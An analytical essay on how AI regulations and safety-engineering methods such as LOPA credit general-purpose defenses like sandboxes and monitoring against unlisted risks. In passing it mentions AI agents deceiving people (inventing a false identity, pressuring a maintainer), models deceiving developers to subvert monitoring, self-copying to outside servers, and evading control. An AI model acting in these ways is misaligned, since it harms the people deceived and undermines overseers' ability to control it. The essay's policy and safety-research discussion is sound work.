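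Loss of control is the most useful entry for general-purpose defenses. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Like the row "acts outside its assigned workspace", this definition describes an unsafe state that a model could reach in many ways, so a provider can link a sandbox to this risk without predicting exactly what the model will try to do.

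The provider may narrow the entry again when it develops scenarios under Measure 2.2. A scenario describes one way the risk could materialize, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. The Code requires an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so the choice of controls depends largely on how the provider writes them. Controls designed for three detailed scenarios may not help in a fourth. A broader scenario, in which the model takes some unexpected action through its network connection, would give the provider a reason to restrict the connection itself.

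Two recitals, which explain the Code's principles, could affect how people read the measures. Recital (f) encourages "targeted methods that specifically address risks while maintaining beneficial capabilities", such as reducing biological dangers without unduly harming medical research. This is a reasonable objection to some capability limits, since removing all biology from a model's training data would also make the model less useful to doctors. The objection applies much less to a sandbox that blocks unapproved network addresses, because the sandbox doesn't change what the model knows. The recital also supports alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient, so it does not rule out broad methods.

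Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. It concludes that providers should take trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks, but it doesn't recommend broad defenses against risks they fail to identify.

### Safeguards that the Code does not tie to one risk

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations, meaning safeguards against harm from the model. They must be appropriate and withstand people who try to get around them. Samwald and colleagues give examples but make none compulsory. Several are general-purpose defenses, such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, or giving access to a few vetted users before everyone else. Another example is a defense against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. The provider doesn't have to match each mitigation to one risk, as long as the mitigations together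 keep the systemic risks acceptable.

The Code does require general-purpose defenses under Commitment 6, on security, where its requirements are firmer. Appendix 4.4 calls for "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". Appendix 4.5 adds software on all networks and devices that detects suspicious activity, and a security team to respond to alerts. A provider may replace these measures only with alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

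However, the stated objective of the sandbox is to reduce the risk that a model steals its own weights, the numerical values that determine its behavior. A sandbox designed only for this might not prevent other harmful acts. The weights of an advanced model take up so much storage that the provider could make theft much harder by limiting how much data leaves its network. A short email to a stranger would fall far below that limit. The provider would comply with this item of the Code but remain exposed to the failure in the coding company's example.

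The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and it ends when the provider publishes the weights. It protects the provider's models and infrastructure, so it wouldn't provide a sandbox for the coding company's customers, who may run the agent on their own computers.

Measure 3.2 addresses surprises more directly by requiring the provider to include open-ended tests "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The provider runs these tests as part of analyzing a risk it has already identified, but testers may notice something else. For example, a team studying cyberattacks might see an agent invent a false identity to get help from a stranger. The provider must consider relevant information about the model when it compiles its list of risks, so the finding could lead to a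 new entry before release.

Appendix 3 sets quality standards for these tests and also covers safeguards. Providers examine whether a safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. They can do this for a sandbox without naming the failure it will contain. But the depth of testing depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguard when it declares a risk acceptable. If a sandbox guards only against unanticipated failures, the provider doesn't rely on it for any such decision and so has little duty under Appendix 3 to check that it works.

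The safety margin in Measure 4.1 may be the strongest basis for defenses against unforeseen failures. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for uncertainty, including in the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If earlier assessments repeatedly missed important dangers, the provider should leave a wider margin. A good sandbox could justify a narrower one. Samwald and colleagues don't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it, and CSET notes that providers set their own level of acceptable risk, so a provider could set only a token margin.

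The provider then explains all this to the AI Office in a report on the model. Measure 7.3 requires a description of all safety mitigations and their limitations, so a general-purpose defense belongs in the report even if it matches no single risk. The provider must also compare the systemic risks with and without its safeguards. That comparison would show the benefit of the sandbox only for the risks in the report.

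### California, New York and the closed list

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI laws, is concerned with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

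- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list is closed and leaves out some serious accidents. Suppose a model recommends drug doses in a hospital chain and a nurse approves each one. A subtle error in the recommendations injures 60 patients before anyone notices the pattern. The model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything like a crime or evaded control, so the harm would fall outside the definition. Yet the legislature mentions malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk in its findings.

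"Evading control", by contrast, is as broad as "loss of control" in the European code. A developer can easily name it as the risk that a sandbox addresses, and the law doesn't require the developer to predict how the model would escape. The threshold for harm is harder to meet. An agent pressured a software maintainer during the AI Security Institute's test, but nobody suggested that the incident could have killed 50 people.

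SB 53 prescribes very few controls. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. Two of these are how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments". This ties safeguards to the closed list of catastrophic risks, but only loosely, because the developer doesn't have to match each safeguard to one kind of catastrophe. Other topics include the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A developer would naturally mention sandboxes and monitoring under these topics, but the law leaves the choice to the developer.

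Under SB 53, a developer must follow the safeguards it includes in its framework. A company that commits to running all internal agents in a sandbox breaks the law if it quietly stops. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary general-purpose defense binding, though this might lead cautious developers to commit to less.

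Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anomaly detection would help a developer notice such deception, but the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that monitors its models poorly will therefore discover and report fewer incidents.

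From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to add any new kind of danger to the list on its own initiative.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares some key definitions with California's law, according to a law firm's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds and covers the same kinds of conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks,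 as the law firm Davis Polk puts it, and developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

New York's act differs in giving a new state office the power to make rules, which could matter for general-purpose defenses. When Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, she said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch stops a system whatever has gone wrong. If the office required one, New York would go further than California by prescribing a particular general-purpose defense.

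Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This approach leaves most decisions about particular safeguards to developers.

### Unknown risks in the NIST framework

The clearest American guidance on unknown risks is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It organizes risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organization maps the risks of a system, measures them, and plans responses to those with high priority. Under these steps, as in the other texts, a danger that nobody has mapped gets no planned response.

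But the NIST framework also recommends that organizations regularly look for and track unanticipated risks, and have procedures for responding to and recovering from previously unknown ones. It advises them to have a way to override or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, to make someone responsible for doing so, and to document the risks they can't measure. The coding company could follow this advice by giving one engineer the authority to shut down every agent at once, and by rehearsing how to restore customers' data afterwards.

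No inspector enforces the framework, so a company can adopt the mapping exercise and ignore the rest. The framework could still have some legal influence through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks but doesn't require them to adopt any particular recommendation.

### How assessors are likely to apply the rules

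Nobody has yet assessed a system under Article 9, so its practical effect is not yet known. The technical standards that would help providers comply are late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for the Digital Omnibus. The Commission will also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. Until the standards and guidelines settle the meaning of "targeted", careful companies will probably prefer the narrow reading and record at least one listed risk for every measure.

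Habits from other industries also favor tying controls to named risks. Article 9 lets companies combine its requirements with the risk management that other EU laws demand. A manufacturer of medical devices that contain AI will probably extend its existing risk file, which lists a control and a residual risk for each hazard. Its assessors know how to check such a file, but they have much less practice judging whether a sandbox protects well enough against a hazard the file doesn't list.

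The provider will often be the first to assess its own system. The Omnibus lists the systems that outside certification bodies can seek approval to assess, and the only Annex III uses on the list are biometric identification, biometric categorization and emotion recognition. The company with the applicant-ranking agent would therefore judge its own compliance, and a public authority might look at the file only after a complaint. That leaves the company free to give a sandbox generous credit toward compliance, or to decide that it doesn't need one.

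For general-purpose models, the AI Office has more room to look beyond the categories. Samwald and colleagues want readers to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. That would favor accepting a broad defense that plainly works, even if the provider can't tie its benefit to one scenario. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code to show how a developer could write its policy. The August 2025 version includes monitoring after release to detect *unexpected* misuse or hazardous capabilities. At least one group of specialists therefore saw nothing in the Code to prevent a developer from relying on monitoring for this purpose.

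The AI Office needs enough people to make such judgments. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following the latest AI developments and considering what they meant for the office's work. An understaffed regulator is more likely to check whether a report covers the four specified risks than to look for what it missed.

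The Omnibus lets the AI Office do more than review documents. For the AI systems under its direct supervision, the office can inspect business premises, order companies to give it access to the systems, and appoint outside experts. An expert with that access could try to break out of a sandbox, which would reveal far more about the sandbox than its entry in a table. It is too early to say how often the office will do this.

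In California, officials may rarely have to judge whether a safeguard fits a risk. The state can seek civil penalties if a large developer violates its own framework or makes misleading claims about it. It doesn't have to approve the framework first, so no official decides how much a sandbox counts as a safeguard.

The following table compares the texts by their wording alone.

| Text | Is the list of risks closed? | Must a control address a listed risk? | Is a general-purpose defense required regardless? |
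|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No, but it covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks, plus those found after release | Yes, for the measures under paragraph 2(d) | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | There is no list | No, although oversight must be commensurate with the risks | Partly. People must be able to notice anomalies and stop the system, and it must be resilient to errors. Fail-safe plans are optional |
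| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | No. Four risks are compulsory, and the provider must look for others | Not individually. Together, the controls must keep systemic risks acceptable | Yes. Sandboxes and intrusion detection, or equivalent alternatives, mainly to protect model weights |
| California, SB 53 | Yes. Three kinds of conduct, above a threshold of harm | Loosely. Mitigations follow from assessments of catastrophic risk | No. Developers choose their own safeguards and must then keep to them |
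| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes. The same kinds of conduct as in California | Loosely, through the developer's own framework | No, but the governor has raised the possibility of a kill switch |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Planned responses go to the risks with high priority | Recommended only. Ways to deactivate a system and recover from unknown risks |

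## How can these rules put general-purpose defenses at a disadvantage?

None of these texts forbids a sandbox, and the EU's Code of Practice requires one for some purposes. If the rules put general-purpose defenses at a disadvantage, they do so mainly through how companies and assessors judge a control's value. A company that has to justify its safety spending will favor controls whose value it can demonstrate, and under a traceability rule it has to demonstrate that value separately for each named risk.

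### How chemical engineers give credit

A control's credit is the risk reduction that a regulator or assessor accepts that it provides. Chemical engineers have unusually strict rules for granting credit, under a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). A team first works out what could go wrong in a plant, and an analyst then checks whether a given scenario has enough protection. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA*, each scenario pairs one cause with one consequence, and analysts assess these pairs one at a time.

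The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs and multiplies that by the probability that each protective measure fails when needed. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a draft international standard from 2000 that contains an example. About once in ten years, a chemical reactor loses its cooling water. The pressure rises and could burst a column, which would release flammable vapor. The engineers credit five measures:

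- Strict control of electrical equipment makes ignition ten times less likely.
- The control system shuts off the steam that heats the reactor. It fails one time in ten.
- An alarm prompts an operator to shut off the steam. This also fails one time in ten.
- Restricted access makes it ten times less likely that anyone is nearby.
- A relief valve lets out the pressure. It fails one time in 100.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

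The calculated frequency is therefore once in ten million years. The draft uses the term "independent protection layer" only for measures that meet six requirements, and in this example it lists only the relief valve as such a layer. The coding company's sandbox would fail at least one of the six requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | The coding company's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | The layer cuts the identified risk at least tenfold | Fails for any hazard where it prevents less than 90 percent of the risk |
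| Availability | The layer works at least 90 percent of the time | Passes if it runs whenever the agent runs |
| Specificity | Its sole purpose is to prevent or limit one hazardous event | Fails, because it limits damage from many kinds of event |
| Independence | It doesn't depend on other layers against the same danger | Passes if it shares no weakness with the other controls |
| Dependability | People can count on it to do its job | Depends on how well the company configures it |
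| Auditability | People can easily test it at regular intervals | Passes, since testers can try to reach blocked addresses |

The specificity requirement applies to the hazardous event, not its cause. A relief valve opens whether the pressure rose from a cooling failure or a stuck steam valve, so engineers can credit it as a safeguard without foreseeing every cause. But they still have to name the event, and a sandbox is most valuable against events that nobody has named.

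Some versions of LOPA don't mention specificity. AIChE requires layers to be effective, independent and auditable, and so does *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. But analysts judge effectiveness against the scenario they are working on, so a layer that would help only in some other accident still gets no credit. The British guidance is stricter than the draft in that it applies its requirements to every layer that gets credit.

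There are good reasons to be strict. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes what several companies found when they checked their relief valves. The valves themselves failed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time. But in 1 to 4 percent of cases, workers had left a nearby shutoff valve closed, which made the relief valve useless, even though the shutoff valve was tagged as sealed open. The coding company could likewise leave its sandbox open to the internet, and an assessor who accepted the word "sandbox" in a table would not know.

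Strictness can also make a risk analysis too pessimistic. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that an analyst who gives no credit to a layer that depends partly on another ignores the partial protection it provides. Giving that layer full credit, however, would be too optimistic.

### General measures that count for little or nothing

The British guidance covers one scenario, in which a gasoline tank overflows and the vapor forms a cloud and explodes. Some sites have software that looks for stuck gauges and unscheduled movements of fuel, which is a form of anomaly detection. The guidance calls this software useful but doesn't allow analysts to count it as a layer, because it isn't built to the required standard and typically relies on the same operator who already has to stop the transfer. Analysts may use it only to support a better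 reliability figure for that operator.

A gas detector by itself isn't a layer either, because a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time. By that standard, the coding company's anomaly detection would get no credit unless something reliably stopped the agent after an alarm.

Occasional checks by staff don't count as a layer of protection, though scheduled checks under a written procedure can. Fire protection doesn't count against the explosion, because it can neither stop the cloud from exploding nor shield people from the blast. The wall around a tank doesn't count against the explosion either, but it may count in a separate analysis of groundwater pollution. Evacuation procedures don't count when the analyst considers everyone at risk, because they may protect only some of them. Training and preventive maintenance don't count either, according to slides from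 a Purdue University course.

Most of these judgments are reasonable for the scenario being analyzed. But evacuation procedures would also help in a toxic leak, a warehouse fire, or an accident nobody has imagined. If they don't count as a full layer of protection in any single analysis, nobody adds up their partial benefits across scenarios.

LOPA does let analysts count some general features of a site, such as shift patterns and controls on ignition sources, as "conditional modifiers". These are probabilities that affect how bad the outcome is. Bridges and Dowell, who helped to create LOPA, now recommend leaving them out because analysts misuse them to "cook" the numbers. In the reactor example, that would remove the credit for restricted access and for control of electrical equipment, making the calculated frequency 100 times higher without any change at the plant.

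### Budgets, pass marks and later cuts

Suppose the coding company can afford either a better secret scanner or a stricter sandbox. The scanner would lower the residual risk listed for leaked credentials. If that risk is delaying approval, the manager will buy the scanner. The sandbox might prevent more harm, but she can't show that it would lower any figure in the table by as much.

Analyzing named risks can also take staff time away from general-purpose defenses. Bridges and colleagues, who are experienced consultants, say that some of LOPA's originators expected analysts to use it on 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios a team identifies. Some of the consultants' clients insist on using it for every scenario. The consultants warn that this overuse leaves fewer resources for finding undiscovered scenarios and maintaining existing protection. This is their opinion rather than a measurement, but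 the same could easily happen at an AI company where a few safety engineers have to fill in a long table.

A targeted control also has an obvious pass mark. The company can require its scanner to catch 990 of 1,000 fake passwords, and the result is evidence about the risk of a leak. It can also test whether its sandbox blocks unapproved addresses, but even a perfect score wouldn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents, because most of the unforeseen harm might happen inside the workspace, where a network block does little.

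For now, general-purpose defenses' lack of a pass mark may not matter much in AI, because targeted controls rarely have one either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that none set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. General-purpose defenses would be at a greater disadvantage if regulators started requiring such thresholds for each named risk.

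A sandbox is also easier to remove later. If the company's risk calculation never counted the sandbox, dropping it leaves the calculated risk the same, so nobody has to explain the change. Programmers notice the sandbox every time it blocks a download they want, and a few years without an incident can make it look unnecessary. But companies can drop specific commitments too. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company removed them from the final version.

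### When the risk already looks low

Companies usually add targeted controls first, because the table calls for them. By the time someone proposes a broader defense, the calculated residual risk may be so low that the proposal looks disproportionate. In the reactor example, the risk already met the company's limit before the engineers considered any further protection. They added another automatic shutoff anyway, but only because most of the equipment was already there and the extra cost was small.

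A very low calculated frequency is often less reliable than it looks. Bridges and colleagues consider any figure below one in 10,000 years meaningless, because mistakes by the same operators and maintenance workers can affect several layers at once. The reactor's figure is 1,000 times lower. An engineer who took it literally would see no reason to add a defense against common-cause failures, even though such failures probably account for most of the remaining risk.

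In the 1990s, some early standards would have required automatic shutdown systems wherever the possible consequences were severe enough, largely regardless of other protection. According to Bridges and colleagues, some of the originators of LOPA needed the method to argue against these requirements for equipment that was already "adequately" safeguarded. The objection was fair, because unnecessary shutdown systems cost money and can cause accidents when a plant restarts. But whether safeguards are adequate depends on which scenarios the analysts have in mind.

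Buncefield illustrates this. Bridges and colleagues consider how an analyst would have assessed an overflowing gasoline tank before the accident. Most would have expected a serious but not catastrophic fire in the walled area around the tank, because engineers believed that gasoline didn't easily explode. They would have dismissed as overkill the layers of protection now considered necessary. In the accident, a series of explosions started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. An analyst would have listed the overflow but underestimated its consequences.

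The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a decision of this kind after the Fukushima accident in 2011. When a reactor core melts, operators may have to release gas so that the containment building doesn't burst. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material, whatever had damaged the core. In November 2012, the NRC staff recommended ordering filters for certain boiling-water reactors. In a presentation, the staff supported the recommendation with a combination of quantitative and qualitative factors, including defense in depth and uncertainty about severe accidents.

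The NRC's cost-benefit method allows for arguments that are hard to quantify. But in early 2013, the commissioners asked the staff to identify earlier decisions in which such arguments had prevailed even though, by the numbers, a change might not have been worth its cost. In March, a majority of the commissioners rejected the filters, according to Beyond Nuclear (2014), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Power Magazine reports that the NRC had estimated the cost of filtered vents at up to $15 million, while others put the equipment at $30 million.

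The parallel is imperfect. The commissioners did order vents that would still work after a core had melted, and those are useful whatever the cause of the accident. They also kept filters under review until August 2015, when they told the staff to stop work on a rule, according to an agency summary that Kearney (2017) reposted in *Hardened Vents and Filtration*. It is unclear from the vote how much each argument counted. Still, the staff's case for a broad defense depended partly on benefits they couldn't express in dollars, which left it open to challenge.

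### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the coding company's four listed hazards would cause an expected loss of $10,000 a year without controls, and all the unlisted hazards together would cause $20,000. A targeted control removes 90 percent of the loss from one listed hazard, so it is worth $9,000 a year. A sandbox removes 30 percent of every loss, listed or not, and costs $5,000 a year.

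How much credit the sandbox earns depends on the assessor's method.

| How the assessor credits the sandbox | Calculation | Credit | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against all four listed hazards, before any targeted controls | 30% of 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Against one listed hazard, before any targeted controls | 30% of 10 | 3 | No |
| Against all four listed hazards, after all four targeted controls | 30% of 4 | 1.2 | No |
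| True benefit after all four targeted controls, including unlisted hazards | 30% of 24 | 7.2 | Yes |

If the company may credit the sandbox against only one hazard, it looks a third as valuable as a targeted control. If the company considers the sandbox last, each targeted control has already reduced its hazard from 10 to 1, leaving 4 in listed losses. The sandbox would reduce those losses by only 1.2, which is less than its cost of 5, so the company rejects it. But it would also have removed 6 of the 20 in unlisted losses, so the company gives up a total benefit of 7.2 to save 5.

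This mistake causes a net loss of 2.2 a year, much less than the 36 that the targeted controls save, so a traceability rule could easily do more good than harm overall in this example. The mistake grows with the unlisted losses. If they were 100 instead of 20, the sandbox would be worth 31.2, but the assessor would still credit it with 1.2.

The rejection would be correct if the unlisted losses were small enough. Writing U for their total, the sandbox is worth its cost when:

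0.3 × (4 + U) > 5

U must therefore exceed about 12.7, or roughly a quarter of the losses the company would face without controls. Companies with short lists are more likely to exceed this level, and Ziosi and colleagues say in their review that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The case against traceability rules depends heavily on how large unlisted losses are in practice, which is a separate question.

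The result also depends on how well the controls work. If the targeted controls removed only half of each listed loss, 20 would remain. The sandbox would then prevent 6 in listed losses, and the company would buy it even without considering unlisted hazards. But the sandbox might work less well against unlisted hazards than listed ones. If it removed less than 19 percent of the unlisted losses, the company would be right to reject it at a price of 5.

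Another assumption is that the sandbox removes 30 percent of whatever the targeted controls leave behind. If it instead stopped only incidents that those controls already stop, it would add nothing for the listed hazards, but the 6 it saves on unlisted hazards would still exceed its cost.

### Could the company list the sandbox against several risks?

A defender of traceability could reply that the company should list the sandbox in every row where it helps, which the AI Act allows. Doing so fully solves one of the problems in the example. If the company considers the sandbox before the targeted controls, listing it in two rows is enough to raise the sandbox's credit from 3 to 6, which is more than it costs.

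The reply doesn't help if the company considers the sandbox last, because the sandbox already earns credit in all four rows and that credit totals 1.2. If the company considers the sandbox first, the sandbox earns 12 and each targeted control is worth 6.3 instead of 9. The company would then buy everything, the right decision in this example, as long as each targeted control costs less than 6.3.

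However, considering the sandbox first would give the right answer for the wrong reason. If there were no unlisted hazards, a company with all four targeted controls would pay 5 for an extra benefit of 1.2. Considering a control last is a sensible way to find out what it adds. The error comes from leaving out the unlisted losses, and changing the number or order of the rows cannot correct it.

The company could also look for more hazards and add them to the table. Suppose it finds one that accounts for 10 of the 20 in unlisted losses. Adding this hazard raises the sandbox's credit by 3, to 4.2, but the credit falls to 1.5 once the company adds a targeted control. A longer list is good for safety, but it adds much to the sandbox's credit only while the new hazards lack targeted controls.

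Under LOPA's draft requirements, extra rows wouldn't help the sandbox. A control must cut a loss tenfold to get credit, so a targeted control that removes 90 percent of the loss just qualifies. The sandbox leaves 70 percent, so it gets no credit whether it appears in one row or four. Seven independent measures of the same strength would together cut the loss more than tenfold (0.7⁷ is about 0.08), but an analyst who judged them separately would credit none of them.

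AI assessors don't have to adopt so high a threshold, and none of the AI laws sets one. If assessors accept partial reductions and let the company name several risks, much of the disadvantage disappears. But a sandbox would still get no credit for protecting against hazards that nobody has listed, which is the main reason to want one.

### What developers' own policies contain

If tying controls to named risks draws attention away from other dangers, developers' written policies might show it. Stelling and colleagues, from the research organization SaferAI, scored 12 frontier safety frameworks, developers' published policies for severe risks from their most advanced models. They used 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means a policy doesn't mention a topic, and 10 percent means it barely acknowledges it.

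No policy scored above 10 percent on finding unknown risks, and nearly all scored zero. Amazon and G42 suggest that adversarial testing may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 policies also scored 10 percent or less on monitoring released models for new risks. Most policies focus on two to four areas, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

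The policies cover containment in more detail. In this study, containment means security measures that prevent someone from stealing a model or the model from copying itself elsewhere. Scores ranged from zero to 74 percent, and Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages of detail. Many of these measures would also help against other dangers. Developers seem willing to describe a broad defense in detail when it has a specific purpose, such as preventing theft.

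Stelling and colleagues counted only written commitments, so companies that scored low on unknown risks may still be doing something about them. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing in 2022, but the researchers were reluctant to give credit for a practice that may have ended. A company could also have strong sandboxes to contain unexpected failures but no process for finding new risks.

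Another assessor might have rated these policies more generously. The Future of Life Institute compared several of them and found some partial processes for identifying new risks. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and Google DeepMind says it will keep assessing whether severe risks could arise in other areas. Anthropic and OpenAI both use adversarial testing and reward people who report flaws, either of which could reveal unexpected problems.

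The timing also makes it difficult to blame the law. The Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI policies that both groups examined date from April to September 2025, before California's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce the EU's duties. Most of these developers had therefore focused on a few named risks before any binding rule required it, so a rule might reinforce that habit but can't have created it. Many of the 12 companies have since revised their policies. The scores don't cover the separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 or the new version of its main policy from February 2026.

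None of this evidence directly measures the effect of a traceability rule. To do that, a researcher would need to compare similar developers with and without such a rule, or the same developers before and after one, and record how much each spent on sandboxes and monitoring as well as on targeted controls. Stelling and colleagues plan to keep their scoring method fixed, so later rounds could at least show whether written commitments on unknown risks grow or shrink now that binding rules apply.

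## How often do serious failures come from dangers that nobody listed?

In the worked example, the coding company was right to buy the sandbox only if its losses from unlisted dangers exceeded about $12,700 a year. A trace table can't show how large those losses are. Safety engineers have argued for more than 40 years about whether anyone can estimate them, and a few have tried. AI developers have much less evidence to work with, although several recent surprises show how their tests can miss a danger.

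### Why nobody can prove that a list is complete

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A risk analysis covers only the N scenarios that the analyst has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they would never trust its results because the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agree that the list is always incomplete, but they reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. Their reply is good when the alternatives are about equally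 well understood, but weaker when one is much newer than the others.

Their solution is to add one more category, "other", for every scenario not on the list. The analyst then has to give this category a probability, using whatever evidence there is. The analyst always knows at least that no scenario of this kind has happened yet, because any that had would be on the list. Bayes' theorem shows how much to revise the probability in light of that evidence.

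Suppose the coding company has run 1,000 agents for a year without a serious failure from an unlisted danger. Before that year, it thought the rate of such failures was equally likely to be one in 100 agent-years, one in 1,000, or one in 10,000.

| True frequency | Chance of a clean year with 1,000 agents | Probability after the clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 29% |
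| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 71% |

The year without serious unforeseen failures practically rules out frequent ones but provides little evidence about rarer ones. If the company grew to 30,000 agents, even the lowest of these frequencies would mean three such failures a year.

Using the clean record this way is also flawed because the analyst moves each surprise onto the list after it happens, which resets the count of "other" failures to zero. A company that had a new kind of accident every year would always show no failures under "other". To learn from experience, the analyst has to keep counting past surprises as "other" failures even after listing them.

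Nuclear regulators call this problem completeness uncertainty. The NRC distinguishes it from uncertainty about the numbers in a model and uncertainty about the model itself. Its guidance addresses the problem partly through monitoring, feedback and corrective action. A draft of the guidance applied the term both to phenomena that nobody has recognized and to known factors that analysts have no agreed way to model.

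In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue that a quantitative risk analysis can't include failure modes nobody has discovered. Their example is a shutdown at the South Texas Project nuclear plant in December 1995. An electrical fault stopped the reactor, and 3 of its 57 control rods came to rest slightly above the bottom of the core. The rods had passed their usual test after the last refueling. Investigators, whose work Kee contributed to, found that fuel assemblies of a new design could buckle after exposure to radiation. The electrical fault was also a surprise, caused by a wire pinched during maintenance.

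Nothing serious happened, because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than necessary. They had not added that margin to guard against buckled fuel.

Wortman and Kee are right that nobody could have calculated the probability of the buckling in advance, but that doesn't mean we can't estimate how often surprises happen as a group. An insurer can't predict which of its customers will have a bizarre accident, but it can count how many did last year. The difficulty is finding a large enough group of similar cases.

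Risk analyses are also incomplete partly by choice. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a speech he gave after more than 60 years in the field, Garrick (2018) calls incompleteness the main criticism of risk analysis. He says that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but often don't, because regulations don't require them and managers think compliance is enough. For example, nuclear analysts could do much more to model how a plant would recover from a severe accident. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) also note, in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem.

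### How much risk did earlier analyses miss?

The most useful numbers come from *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a NASA-funded paper on how far the true risk of a new system exceeds the risk that analysts can calculate from what they know.

For the Space Shuttle, they started from a risk model that NASA built after losing Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Other analysts had used the model to estimate in hindsight how dangerous each earlier flight had been. Their estimate for the first flight was a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. One earlier prediction was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, though another was 1 in 35.

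Benjamin then removed from the model what the two accidents had taught NASA. The difference measures how much risk a careful analyst would have missed. Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke apart, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have calculated at the time. By the 87th flight, the ratio was about three.

There were enough rocket launches to compare failure rates early and late in each program. The comparisons for reactors and other machines were rougher.

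| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors (core melting) | 4 to 10 |
| Hydromechanical devices | About 6 |
| Space Shuttle, before the 25th flight | About 5 |
| US Army systems, such as helicopters and radar | About 3 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Delta rocket | About 1 |

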